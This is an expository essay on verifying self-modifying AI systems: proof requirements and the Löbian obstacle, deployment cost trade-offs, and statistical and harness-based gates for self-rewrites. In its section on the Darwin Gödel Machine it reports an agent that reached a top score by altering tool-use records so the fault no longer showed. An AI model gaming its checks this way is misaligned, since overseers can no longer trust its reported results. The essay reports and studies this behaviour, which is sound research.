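Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the obstacle in a simple design that they call the suggester-verifier architecture. It has a default action, the fallback, which could be to do nothing. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes another action, together with a proof that

expected utility of the action ≥ expected utility of the fallback

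A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the system takes the suggested action; otherwise, it takes the fallback. The division of labour is the same as in proof-carrying code. If the axioms are true, the system's expected utility is never lower than the fallback's, however bad the suggester is.

Suppose the suggested action installs a new suggester-verifier whose fallback is at least as good as the old fallback. The suggester must prove that the new version will do at least as well as the new fallback. The new version's code allows two cases. If the new verifier rejects a suggestion, the new version takes the new fallback and so does exactly as well. If the new verifier accepts, there is a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the new fallback.

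To finish the argument, the old version must infer from "a proof exists" that the action is at least as good as the new fallback. If both versions use the same formal system T, then T must prove that whatever it proves about these actions is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, including actions that are plainly worse.

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show how adding an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy leads to bad decisions. A system must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. The axiom lets it treat such proofs as reliable, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Without the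 axiom, the system can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

Gödel machines run into the obstacle too. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a Gödel machine that rejects a rewrite keeps running unchanged, and it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and it might by luck approve the best possible action. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is.

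Schmidhuber expected some target theorems to be easy to prove, for example that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, the machine may fail to prove even that. The optimality theorem would still be true, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, but there might be no such rewrites.

### Ways round the obstacle

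One solution is to let each version use slightly weaker axioms than the one before. The weakest set, T₀, consists of the standard axioms of set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A system using T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. After seven rewrites, the system can't use this argument again. Starting from T₁,₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, but the number would still be finite and each successor would have to accept weaker axioms.

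Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can trust the next, so the rewrites can continue forever. However, each system trusts its successor only about statements of the form "this condition holds at every step," where a program can check the condition. The ledger's sum rule and similar safety properties have this form. The restriction also avoids the procrastination paradox, because "someone will eventually press the button" is a liveness property and doesn't have this form. Fallenstein and Soares add that comparisons of expected reward can have it if the system can compute all the quantities and gives later rewards less and less weight.

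Another option is to restrict what the system may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may take no actions of its own and only helps to find proofs. For a self-modifying system, this means putting some of its code off limits. If that code includes the proof checker and the acceptance rule, the same checker examines every proof before the system acts on it, so no version has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. However, the system can then never improve its checker or adopt better axioms by itself. For AI systems that write ordinary software, this seems a minor drawback, since a checker needs few improvements and people can make them.

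Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the system prove that a safety proof will exist for each of its successor's actions, rather than prove that the actions will be safe. In the suggester-verifier model, this follows directly from the successor's code, at least for the actions its verifier accepts. The system never takes the forbidden step from "provable" to "true". The people who chose the axioms have to take that step instead, but they were already relying on the axioms being true.

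Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic that keeps self-referring sentences must drop or limit one of the rules behind Löb's theorem, so it loses some conclusions that ordinary logic allows.

Finally, a system could accept high probability instead of proof. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that plans in advance what to do in every situation it might face. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, then for every plan that involves self-modification there is an equally good plan without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer changing itself.

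Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because a single calculation determines everything and no version has to trust another. They also prove a similar result for agents that decide one situation at a time, but it needs an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", roughly that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. They say such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice. Using probability doesn't automatically solve the problem either, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

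### Useful rewrites that have no proof

The most practical objection to requiring proof is that it rules out most useful rewrites. People often improve programs without proof, by trying a new version, measuring it and keeping it if it does better. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But the ledger's fast memory is a counterexample, because an hour of measurements could show that it saves time even if no proof existed.

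The objection is even stronger for systems that learn. Training a neural network changes millions or billions of numbers at once, and whether the new network is better usually depends on facts about the world, such as what people will ask it. Even a proof would depend on assumptions about those facts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a system must assume probabilities for its environment before it can prove anything about that environment, and that the choice of probabilities is arbitrary. On this view, the system's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

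That argument doesn't carry over to proofs about code. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a future version's source code. A proof that the ledger's new version returns the same balances as the old one needs no assumptions about which payments customers will make. An AI system can also choose a plain rewrite that it can prove correct over a clever one that it can't.

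How many rewrites a proof requirement rules out therefore depends on what the system has to prove. The Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than anything it could find by waiting, which excludes nearly every change whose value depends on the outside world. The argument from accumulating failure justifies only a much weaker requirement, that no rewrite cause a serious failure. For the ledger, the acceptance rule could require a proof that the fast memory always returns the correct balance and use measurements to check whether it saves time. The proof requirement would then block every version that created money, and a mistake about speed would slow each payment by a few milliseconds until someone reversed the change.

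## Whether a demand for proof keeps a system from acting in time

A bank can easily wait for a proof that a faster ledger returns the right balances, because the old ledger still works. Waiting is much harder if thieves are using a fault in the old ledger to create money. Cases like this support an argument against requiring proof:

1. A deployed system faces deadlines, and it can meet some of them only by changing its code.
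2. The search for a proof has no general time limit.
3. Keeping the old code during the search is also a choice, and it can do harm.
4. So a rule of "no change without proof" sometimes causes more harm than it prevents.

It is hard to dispute that a demand for proof can keep a system from acting in time, since one urgent fix whose proof is finished too late is enough to show it. It is less clear how often this happens and whether a more modest proof requirement would avoid it.

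### Steunebrink's version

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, applied the argument to AI systems that improve themselves. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Kumar (2016) quotes him as saying that designers can't fully describe an agent's environment or foresee its future ones, and that the agent "will not have enough resources (energy, time, inputs) to do the optimal thing". A ledger that rewrites itself can run short of all three, because proof search takes computing power away from payments, customers may need a change before its proof is ready, and the proof may need facts that aren't available yet, such as next month's pattern of payments.

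Steunebrink also writes in the project summary that finding provably beneficial rewrites takes either great foresight or an intractable search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) makes a related criticism, that research on self-improvement usually starts with a candidate rewrite and considers whether the agent can prove it good, leaving out how the agent would find a good candidate. Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine 13 years earlier. At a 2017 workshop, Steunebrink went further in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), calling the approach behind one proposed design principle "wrong and unsafe". The principle would have required any AI system that modifies its own algorithms to keep the whole new system verifiably safe.

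The argument is strong against the Gödel machine but weaker against a requirement to prove one property, such as the sum rule, because that proof needs no facts about next month's payments.

A system can meet most of its deadlines without changing its code. A Gödel machine's problem solver keeps working while its proof searcher runs, and a bank's old ledger keeps processing payments while engineers wait for a proof about the new one. The argument that proof takes too long applies only when the existing code can't do the job, or does it so badly that waiting causes serious harm.

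### What Rice's theorem rules out

The claim that proof search has no general time limit has a mathematical basis. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, which is one that depends on the program's behaviour and not on how its text is written. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has.

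The ledger shows why. Take any program a and any input i, and build this transfer function:

```
def transfer(sender, receiver, x):
    run(a, i)
    faulty_transfer(sender, receiver, x)
```

The first line runs program a on input i without touching the balances. If a never stops, no money moves and the total stays the same. If a does stop, Ann can create money by paying herself. A procedure that could always determine whether a transfer function keeps the sum rule could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

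A similar argument shows that no formula can give an upper limit on how long a proof search must run. If a formula could limit the length of the shortest proof of each provable statement, a searcher could try every possible proof up to that length and learn whether the statement was provable. No procedure can do this for every statement in a consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic. A searcher that keeps trying every possible proof will eventually find one if it exists, but after a week without success it generally can't tell whether the proof is an hour away or doesn't exist.

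It is still possible to prove properties of a particular program. The old ledger, for example, has a two-step proof of the sum rule. Rice's theorem also allows a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects some good programs in order to reject every bad one. Many compilers do the latter when they check types, the rules about what kind of value each variable may hold. A receiver can also require every program to arrive with a proof, as in proof-carrying code. Checking a proof always ends, because the proof has a fixed length.

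The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a procedure could in principle examine them all. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to examine in any practical amount of time.

Programmers and AI systems can save much of that time by writing code that is easy to prove correct. *Your AI Just Wrote 500 Lines of Code*, a practitioner's essay on which programs are provable, recommends pure functions, whose results depend only on their inputs. A pure version of the transfer function would take a list of balances and return a new list, which separate code would save. A proof about the calculation could then ignore what other parts of the program might do partway through it. This can save a lot of work, because three ten-step parts of a program running at the same time can interleave their steps in more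 than five trillion ways.

### Proofs that fit the deadline

A narrow property usually takes less time to prove than full correctness, partly because it takes less time to specify. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification for a real application is often longer and harder to write than the program itself. The sum rule takes one line, and the bank can reuse it for every later version of the ledger.

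An urgent fix can also be designed to have an easy proof. If thieves are paying themselves, the bank can add two lines at the start of the faulty transfer function:

```
if sender == receiver:
    return
```

The earlier attempt to prove the faulty function correct failed only when the two accounts were the same. In that case, the new lines exit the function before any money moves, so the rest of the proof succeeds. Self-transfers then correctly change nothing, and engineers can take their time over a tidier repair.

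Having another party search for the proof, as in proof-carrying code, reduces the receiver's energy use more than its waiting time. The other party may have thousands of computers for the search, but the receiver still can't install the change until the proof arrives.

Some of the proof work can be done before an emergency. A December 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, shows how useful this could be. The company was trying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were gradually enlarging a memory buffer when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. They turned the tool off through a system that sends changes to all servers within seconds.

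Cloudflare used a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The killswitch had worked many times, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. The code skipped the rule correctly, then tried to read a result that the skipped rule had never produced. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

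The mistake had been in the code for years. Cloudflare points out that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and that it did not occur in the company's newer software, written in Rust. A type check is a small proof that the compiler finds by itself. Here the check would have run when someone first compiled the killswitch code, long before anyone needed the switch in a hurry. Emergency tools are good candidates for proof in advance because people use them under pressure and too rarely for ordinary use to test them well.

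### Safe defaults

A safe default is something a system can do without serious harm while a proof is pending. For most improvements, the safe default is to keep running the old version. The fallback action in the suggester-verifier design is another safe default.

If the old version is dangerous, the default may be to switch it off. A bank could close a rarely used feature overnight, but it couldn't stop all payments for a week. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) leaves out services that can be disabled, on the grounds that a site that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it, or should run it only where a break-in wouldn't matter much.

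The right default also depends on what the system protects. A news site might accept some risk of attack to stay online, while a bank might prefer to be offline for an hour. After its outage, Cloudflare planned to make its software "fail open" when it reads a corrupt configuration file, which means returning to a known good state or letting traffic through without scoring it for threats. Some services would probably let customers choose to block the traffic instead.

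### When no default is safe

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, both keeping the old code and installing an untested patch can do serious harm. Many organisations faced this choice in November 2026. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI tools were finding software flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A security executive quoted in the article says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full set of tests. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to outages at several banks and the US National Security Agency.

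Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that such disruption is like closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. The comparison is fair for flaws that attackers are likely to use. But of the roughly 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, only 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited by mid-November. Attackers may yet use more of them, and some attacks go unnoticed. Still, taking an extra day to prove a patch correct would probably have done little harm in most cases.

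It is hard to know which flaws leave enough time for a proof. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*. That is still plenty of time for a proof. But attackers act much sooner when someone publishes working attack code, and the security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation that used such code happened within 48 hours of its release.

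A moving vehicle has even less time. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres every second, and hard braking takes about four seconds and 64 metres. If a tyre bursts and the steering program has to adapt, carrying on with the old program is dangerous, but so is stopping in the fast lane. A ten-minute proof search would finish too late, so engineers have to prove the emergency behaviour safe before the journey, for example by proving a simple fallback controller that can take over. Ordinary software updates can wait until the car is parked.

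### Deploying now or waiting for a proof

Beattie and colleagues turned the choice about security patches into a calculation. An administrator should install a patch as soon as

chance that the patch fails × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of the break-in

The risk of installing a faulty patch falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. The risk of being attacked through the unpatched flaw rises, at least at first, as more attackers learn about it. Of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001, vendors later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of those problems were discovered within 17.5 days. Based on the shape of the data, the study recommends waiting either 10 or 30 days, but notes in a footnote that this advice would work much less well if everybody followed it.

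The advice to wait before installing a fix is now too slow for flaws with public attack code. It also works only if other users install the fix first and find its faults. When an AI system writes a change for one company's own software, there are no other users, so waiting helps only if the company uses the time to test the change or prove it correct.

A similar calculation can compare a proof with deployment under runtime checkers. Let:

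- p be the chance that the change has a fault;
- H be the harm the fault does per hour;
- d be the hours until engineers detect the fault and roll the change back;
- I be the irreversible loss, which rollback can't undo;
- B be the benefit of the change per hour;
- T be the hours needed to get a proof.

If the change goes live at once, the expected harm is p(Hd + I). Waiting for a proof costs BT in lost benefit. So deploying under checkers is better when

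p(Hd + I) < BT

Here are two examples with invented numbers. In the first, a bank improves its account page, and a fault would do no lasting damage. In the second, the bank changes its payment system. This change is much less likely to be faulty, but a fault could send $100 million to accounts from which the bank can't recover it.

| | Account page | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (p) | 2% | 0.1% |
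| Harm per hour (H) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Hours to rollback (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Irreversible loss (I) | $0 | $100 million |
| Benefit per hour (B) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Hours of proof (T) | 24 | 24 |
| Expected harm of deploying now | $500 | about $100,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The bank should deploy the new account page immediately but wait for a proof about the payment system, even though the account page is 20 times as likely to be faulty. The longest worthwhile wait is the expected harm divided by B, which is half an hour for the account page and about 100 hours for the payment system.

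For simplicity, the formula counts the benefit of a change even if the change is faulty, which matters little when p is small. It also assumes that a proof removes all the risk, so it overstates the value of proof if the specification or an axiom might be wrong.

For a flaw under attack, B is the expected harm that the patch would prevent each hour. If the old payment system has a 1% chance per hour of a break-in that would cost $10 million, B is $100,000 an hour, and the longest worthwhile wait for the payment change drops from 100 hours to one. The possible $100 million loss remains, but keeping the old code now also risks a $10 million loss.

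In practice T is uncertain, and a search that runs out of time is evidence about p. Suppose the search for a proof of a correct payment change succeeds within two hours 90% of the time and otherwise takes 500 hours, and that a faulty change never gets a proof. If two hours pass without a proof, the chance of a fault rises from 0.1% to about 1%, because most correct changes would have been proved by then. Deploying now has an expected harm of nearly $1 million, while waiting another 498 hours costs $498,000. A manager who set a two-hour limit and then deployed the change anyway would be releasing it after the chance of a fault had risen about tenfold. The best option may be to write a simpler version that is easier to prove.

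### Faults the checker misses

The calculation so far assumes that a checker notices every fault. Let m be the chance that it misses one, and D the number of hours before somebody finds the fault in another way. The expected harm of deploying becomes

p[(1 − m)Hd + mHD + I]

Suppose the checker for the account page misses one fault in ten. If customers report a missed fault after 24 hours, the expected harm rises from $500 to $2,850, and deploying at once is still better than waiting. If a missed fault lasts 30 days, the expected harm is $72,450, about three times the cost of waiting. A fault that costs $50,000 an hour would rarely go unnoticed for a month, but one that corrupts records without causing visible errors might.

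The bank can also deploy the change and keep working on the proof. If a failed proof step reveals the fault within a day, D is at most 24 hours. This option is useful only when the harm is mostly reversible, because finding the fault the next day would not recover $100 million already lost.

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 shows how a missed fault can also make rollback slower. The company traced the outage to a July update to the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The update had passed its load tests, which mainly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores. On newer machines, parts of a Windows process could get stuck competing for the same lock, which lets only one of them proceed at a time. The servers ran without trouble for over three months, until traffic from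 Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the gateway while an unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of its capacity out of service. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Because the faulty change was months old, the normal rollback tools couldn't quickly remove it, and engineers had to write a new update. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours, according to Lichtenberg. If rollback of the bank's account page took 24 hours instead of half an hour, the expected harm would be $24,000, the same as the cost of waiting for the proof. But a proof would have helped Microsoft only if it covered the servers' use of processing power and memory, which the defect used up. A proof that the gateway always returned correct answers would not have ruled out the defect.

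### What cheaper proofs change

As AI systems get faster at writing proofs, T falls, and waiting makes sense for more changes. If the proof about the account page took 15 minutes instead of 24 hours, waiting would cost $250, less than the $500 of expected harm from deploying immediately. Even an easily reversible change would then be worth proving first. But T won't fall to zero, because people still need time to agree on a new specification and review it.

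Cheaper proofs don't reduce I. The payment change could still lose $100 million if the bank deployed it without a proof, or with a proof of the wrong property. Reducing that loss requires a change to the system itself, such as a limit on large transfers or a delay before they become final.

The hourly harm from an unpatched flaw (B) may rise as the time needed for a proof (T) falls, because the AI models that speed up proofs can also help attackers. If T falls from 24 hours to 2.4 while B rises tenfold, waiting for the proof does as much harm as before.

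## Self-modifying systems that test each rewrite instead

A self-modifying system can accept a rewrite because it has worked well so far, without proof that it will keep doing so. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber argued for this approach, which they called experience-based AI, in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*. Such a system makes a small change to itself, observes the results, and either gives the change more influence or drops it. Steunebrink later called the resulting track record a "backward-looking" proof, but it is weaker than a proof in the usual sense because it shows only that the change has helped under the conditions met so far.

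### Experience-based AI

In this design, every change must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Suppose a bank's ledger software, which selects accounts to keep in fast memory, learns a new rule of thumb that people who have just paid a plumber rarely pay anyone else that day.

Changes are fine-grained, so this rule is added on its own, not as part of a new memory system, and engineers know what to blame if payments slow down. Changes are also additive, so the rule doesn't overwrite existing ones and the ledger can fall back on its old behaviour. A tentative rule affects only a few decisions at first. The ledger rates it over time by counting how often it turns out right, since one good week may be luck and customers' habits change. If the rule's record turns bad, the ledger can revert the change by deleting the rule.

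The project summary that Kumar reproduces gives two objections to proof besides the difficulty of finding provably good rewrites. The first is that proofs rely on idealised assumptions about the world and about the constraints people want to impose. The second is that systems that must prove their successors safe meet the Löbian obstacle and come to trust each new version less. An experience-based system avoids this obstacle because it doesn't reason about its successors' proofs. It also needs little foresight to find candidate rewrites, because a small bad change does little harm. However, it still relies on the assumption that future conditions will resemble those in its track record.

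*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also warns that a system might perfectly optimise itself towards a utility function that was flawed from the start. This is a fair criticism of the Gödel machine, but a system that keeps whichever rewrites score well has the same problem if the score is flawed.

Schmidhuber and Steunebrink have both worked on each approach. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine in 2003 and co-wrote the case for experience-based AI in 2016, and the two published a paper on implementing Gödel machines in 2011. To demonstrate the experience-based approach, they point to AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a system that grows from a small "seed" of hand-written code by adding tiny pieces of knowledge. They call it a proof of concept that better systems will probably replace. Steunebrink's 2017 slides cite AERA to show that an implementation exists but give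 no test results, so the useful evidence comes from later systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a coding agent that edits its own code (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). The agent is a program that gives an AI model instructions and tools. Its edits change this program but not the model.

The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs from its benchmark tasks, and the system turns those logs into a proposal for one new feature. The parent then adds that feature to a copy of its own code, and the system runs the copy on the benchmark.

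A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often the system later chooses it as a parent. The system keeps worse agents because they can lead to better ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, the system improved less, since one poor edit made every later improvement harder.

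After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by current standards because the experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, but the gains seem real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

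A less successful side experiment tried to stop the model from pretending to have used a tool, with scores based on records of real tool use. One agent earned the top score after two edits without solving the problem, by changing the records so that the fault no longer showed up. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the scoring code. They would be hard to detect from scores alone, but the archive keeps every edit, so people can see how an agent got its score.

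Several successors change what the system may edit or how it chooses. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also edit the procedure that generates changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by the success of its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' success exactly would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from a limited number of tests.

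### Lucky rewrites

Choosing the best of several test scores favours lucky rewrites. Suppose four rewrites are all exactly as good as the current version, and that each gives a different result from it on 16% of tasks, as often better as worse. With n tasks, the typical error in the measured gain is

√(0.16/n)

or 10 percentage points for 16 tasks and 2.5 points for 256. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of the four will exceed zero by about 1.03 times this amount on average. A system that tests on 16 tasks would therefore see a gain of about 10 points where there is none.

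*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 test items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 test items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

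The effect is most misleading when a system is already good. When the model began with a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Real performance fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing the first and latest versions on only 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check does not improve the rewrites themselves. Several stricter rules for accepting rewrites also failed to produce better final versions than keeping whichever version scored highest.

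### Spending an error budget

A system can require a confidence test before it accepts a change. The test's error level, α, is the maximum probability of accepting a change that doesn't improve the system. At α = 5%, any one test is unlikely to make this mistake, but the risk builds up over many tests, as it does over many unproved rewrites. The chance of accepting at least one useless change can reach about 40% after ten useless proposals and 99.4% after 100.

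Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by fixing a budget δ for the system's whole life and giving each test a share of it. One way to divide the budget is to give test number k the level

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first n tests use up δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is less than δ. The probability of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most the sum of all the shares, so it never exceeds δ. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, as long as each one is valid given everything that came before it.

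With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. A failed test uses up its share too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. For one kind of small but real improvement, with at most 512 observations, Wu and colleagues calculate that their test accepts the change 28.7% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level of the tenth test. More observations improve the chance of acceptance, and the number needed grows slowly from test to test. By their formula, a 90% chance of accepting that improvement requires about 2,400 observations on the first test, about 3,700 on the tenth and about 6,300 on the thousandth. But if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be, the system will eventually stop accepting changes.

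In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each, a quick check on eight cases let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The error budget let none through in any run, and the final versions solved slightly more tasks, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. However, an ordinary test at 5% for every change also let none through in these runs, and it needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

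In further simulations, the budget did reduce mistakes, from 3–4% of runs with the ordinary test to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and its extra strictness also blocked useful changes, so performance ended up lower. The budget seems most worthwhile where even one bad change would be serious.

Wu and colleagues also tried the rule on an image classifier. The rule accepted the first change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh samples. A second change had appeared to add 0.4 points during development, but the fresh samples showed no gain, so the rule rejected it. A 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts some earlier gains in image classification as certified.

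The guarantee requires fresh evidence, but most self-improving systems reuse one benchmark, so their later proposals depend on earlier results from the same tests. Ordinary corrections for repeated testing don't cover this dependence. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that does. The system receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, never the scores. The rule divides the budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current test.

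There can be a great many such sequences. If the system proposes eight changes a round and has accepted three in the first 49 rounds, the number is

C(49, 3) × 8³ ≈ 9.4 million

where C(49, 3) is the number of ways to choose the three rounds. Dividing a 5% budget so finely sounds ruinous, but the size of improvement that the test can detect depends only on the square root of a logarithm of the share. In round 50, a change must be about 2.1 times as large as in the first round for the test to detect it reliably.

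Sun and colleagues compared acceptance rules on a system that improves a program for classifying forest cover, in 30 runs of 200 rounds each. With 2,000 test examples, always accepting the best scorer produced about 390 accepted changes, of which 75 were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final versions improved about as much (7.02 points against 7.04). Dividing the budget equally among all possible tests also avoided false improvements, but the final gain was only 2.35 points.

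Coding agents are harder to test because each attempt at a task can take a long time. Sengupta (2026) adapted the statistical Gödel machine for coding agents in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, but left the gate for edits out of the live coding runs because it took too long.

### The Self-Healing Harness

All these statistical rules are based on average performance, so they can accept a change that fixes many cases but breaks a few that used to work. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to prevent this. A harness is the software around an AI model, including its instructions, tools and memory. In this system, the agent can propose new rules for its own operating instructions, and a gate that it can't edit controls which rules are kept.

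When the agent's performance stalls or drops, the harness records the failure and the agent writes a rule intended to prevent it. For example, an agent that keeps booking flights on the wrong day might add a rule to confirm every date with the customer. The gate replays up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. Protected cases are sessions in which some aspect of the agent's performance was good. To pass, the rule must raise the score it targets by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failure, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more. The date rule might fix the wrong bookings and still fail the gate if it made the agent pester customers who had already given the date.

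A rule that passes can still be retired later. A separate check replays the stored cases under all the rules in force, because rules that work well individually may conflict.

Tayebati and colleagues tested four AI models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, for 16 comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness kept 1,244 and retired 1,062. The harness based 383 of the rejections on replays. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed its target but damaged a protected case, so a gate that checked only the target would have accepted all 211. The true share of harmful rules may be higher, since two protected cases are a small sample of what an agent can do.

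The benefit to overall performance is less certain. Task-completion scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were clearly larger than chance. The experiment had no version that accepted the agents' rules without a gate, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the gate. For tasks that couldn't be replayed, the harness only checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and on one set of tasks this weaker test never rejected a rule.

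Rules that were good individually could also do harm together. In one comparison, the harness's initial advantage of 0.017 became a deficit of 0.016 as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The check on the whole set of rules missed the decline because it replayed only stored failures and reacted only to drops of at least 0.05 in a single case. The harness also raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

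### Faults that agents can fix but don't notice

An agent can't repair a fault it doesn't know about. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), Cao, Deng and Kersting studied programs that AI agents wrote and then improved over several rounds. Each finished program ran without the agent, but many included agent-written runtime checks that could call it back. The researchers then changed the environment in ways that still allowed a program to do its task, and counted a failure when the program's score fell below half its original value.

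The programs played three video games (Seaquest, Kangaroo and Craftax), adjusted the capacity of a simulated online service, or compiled daily reports from a set of apps called AppWorld. The table gives results for the main author model, OpenAI's Codex. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule |
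|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% |

When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

One Seaquest program shows why the checks raised no alarm. In this game a submarine rescues divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board by one. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check had nothing to test and the rescues stopped undetected. The check was correct, but it didn't cover whether the submarine reached any divers. A rule that some diver must be rescued within a time limit would have caught the failure.

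Telling Codex that only its checks could call it back cut the share of missed failures in new programs from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same advice still missed between 84% and 100% of failures in AppWorld.

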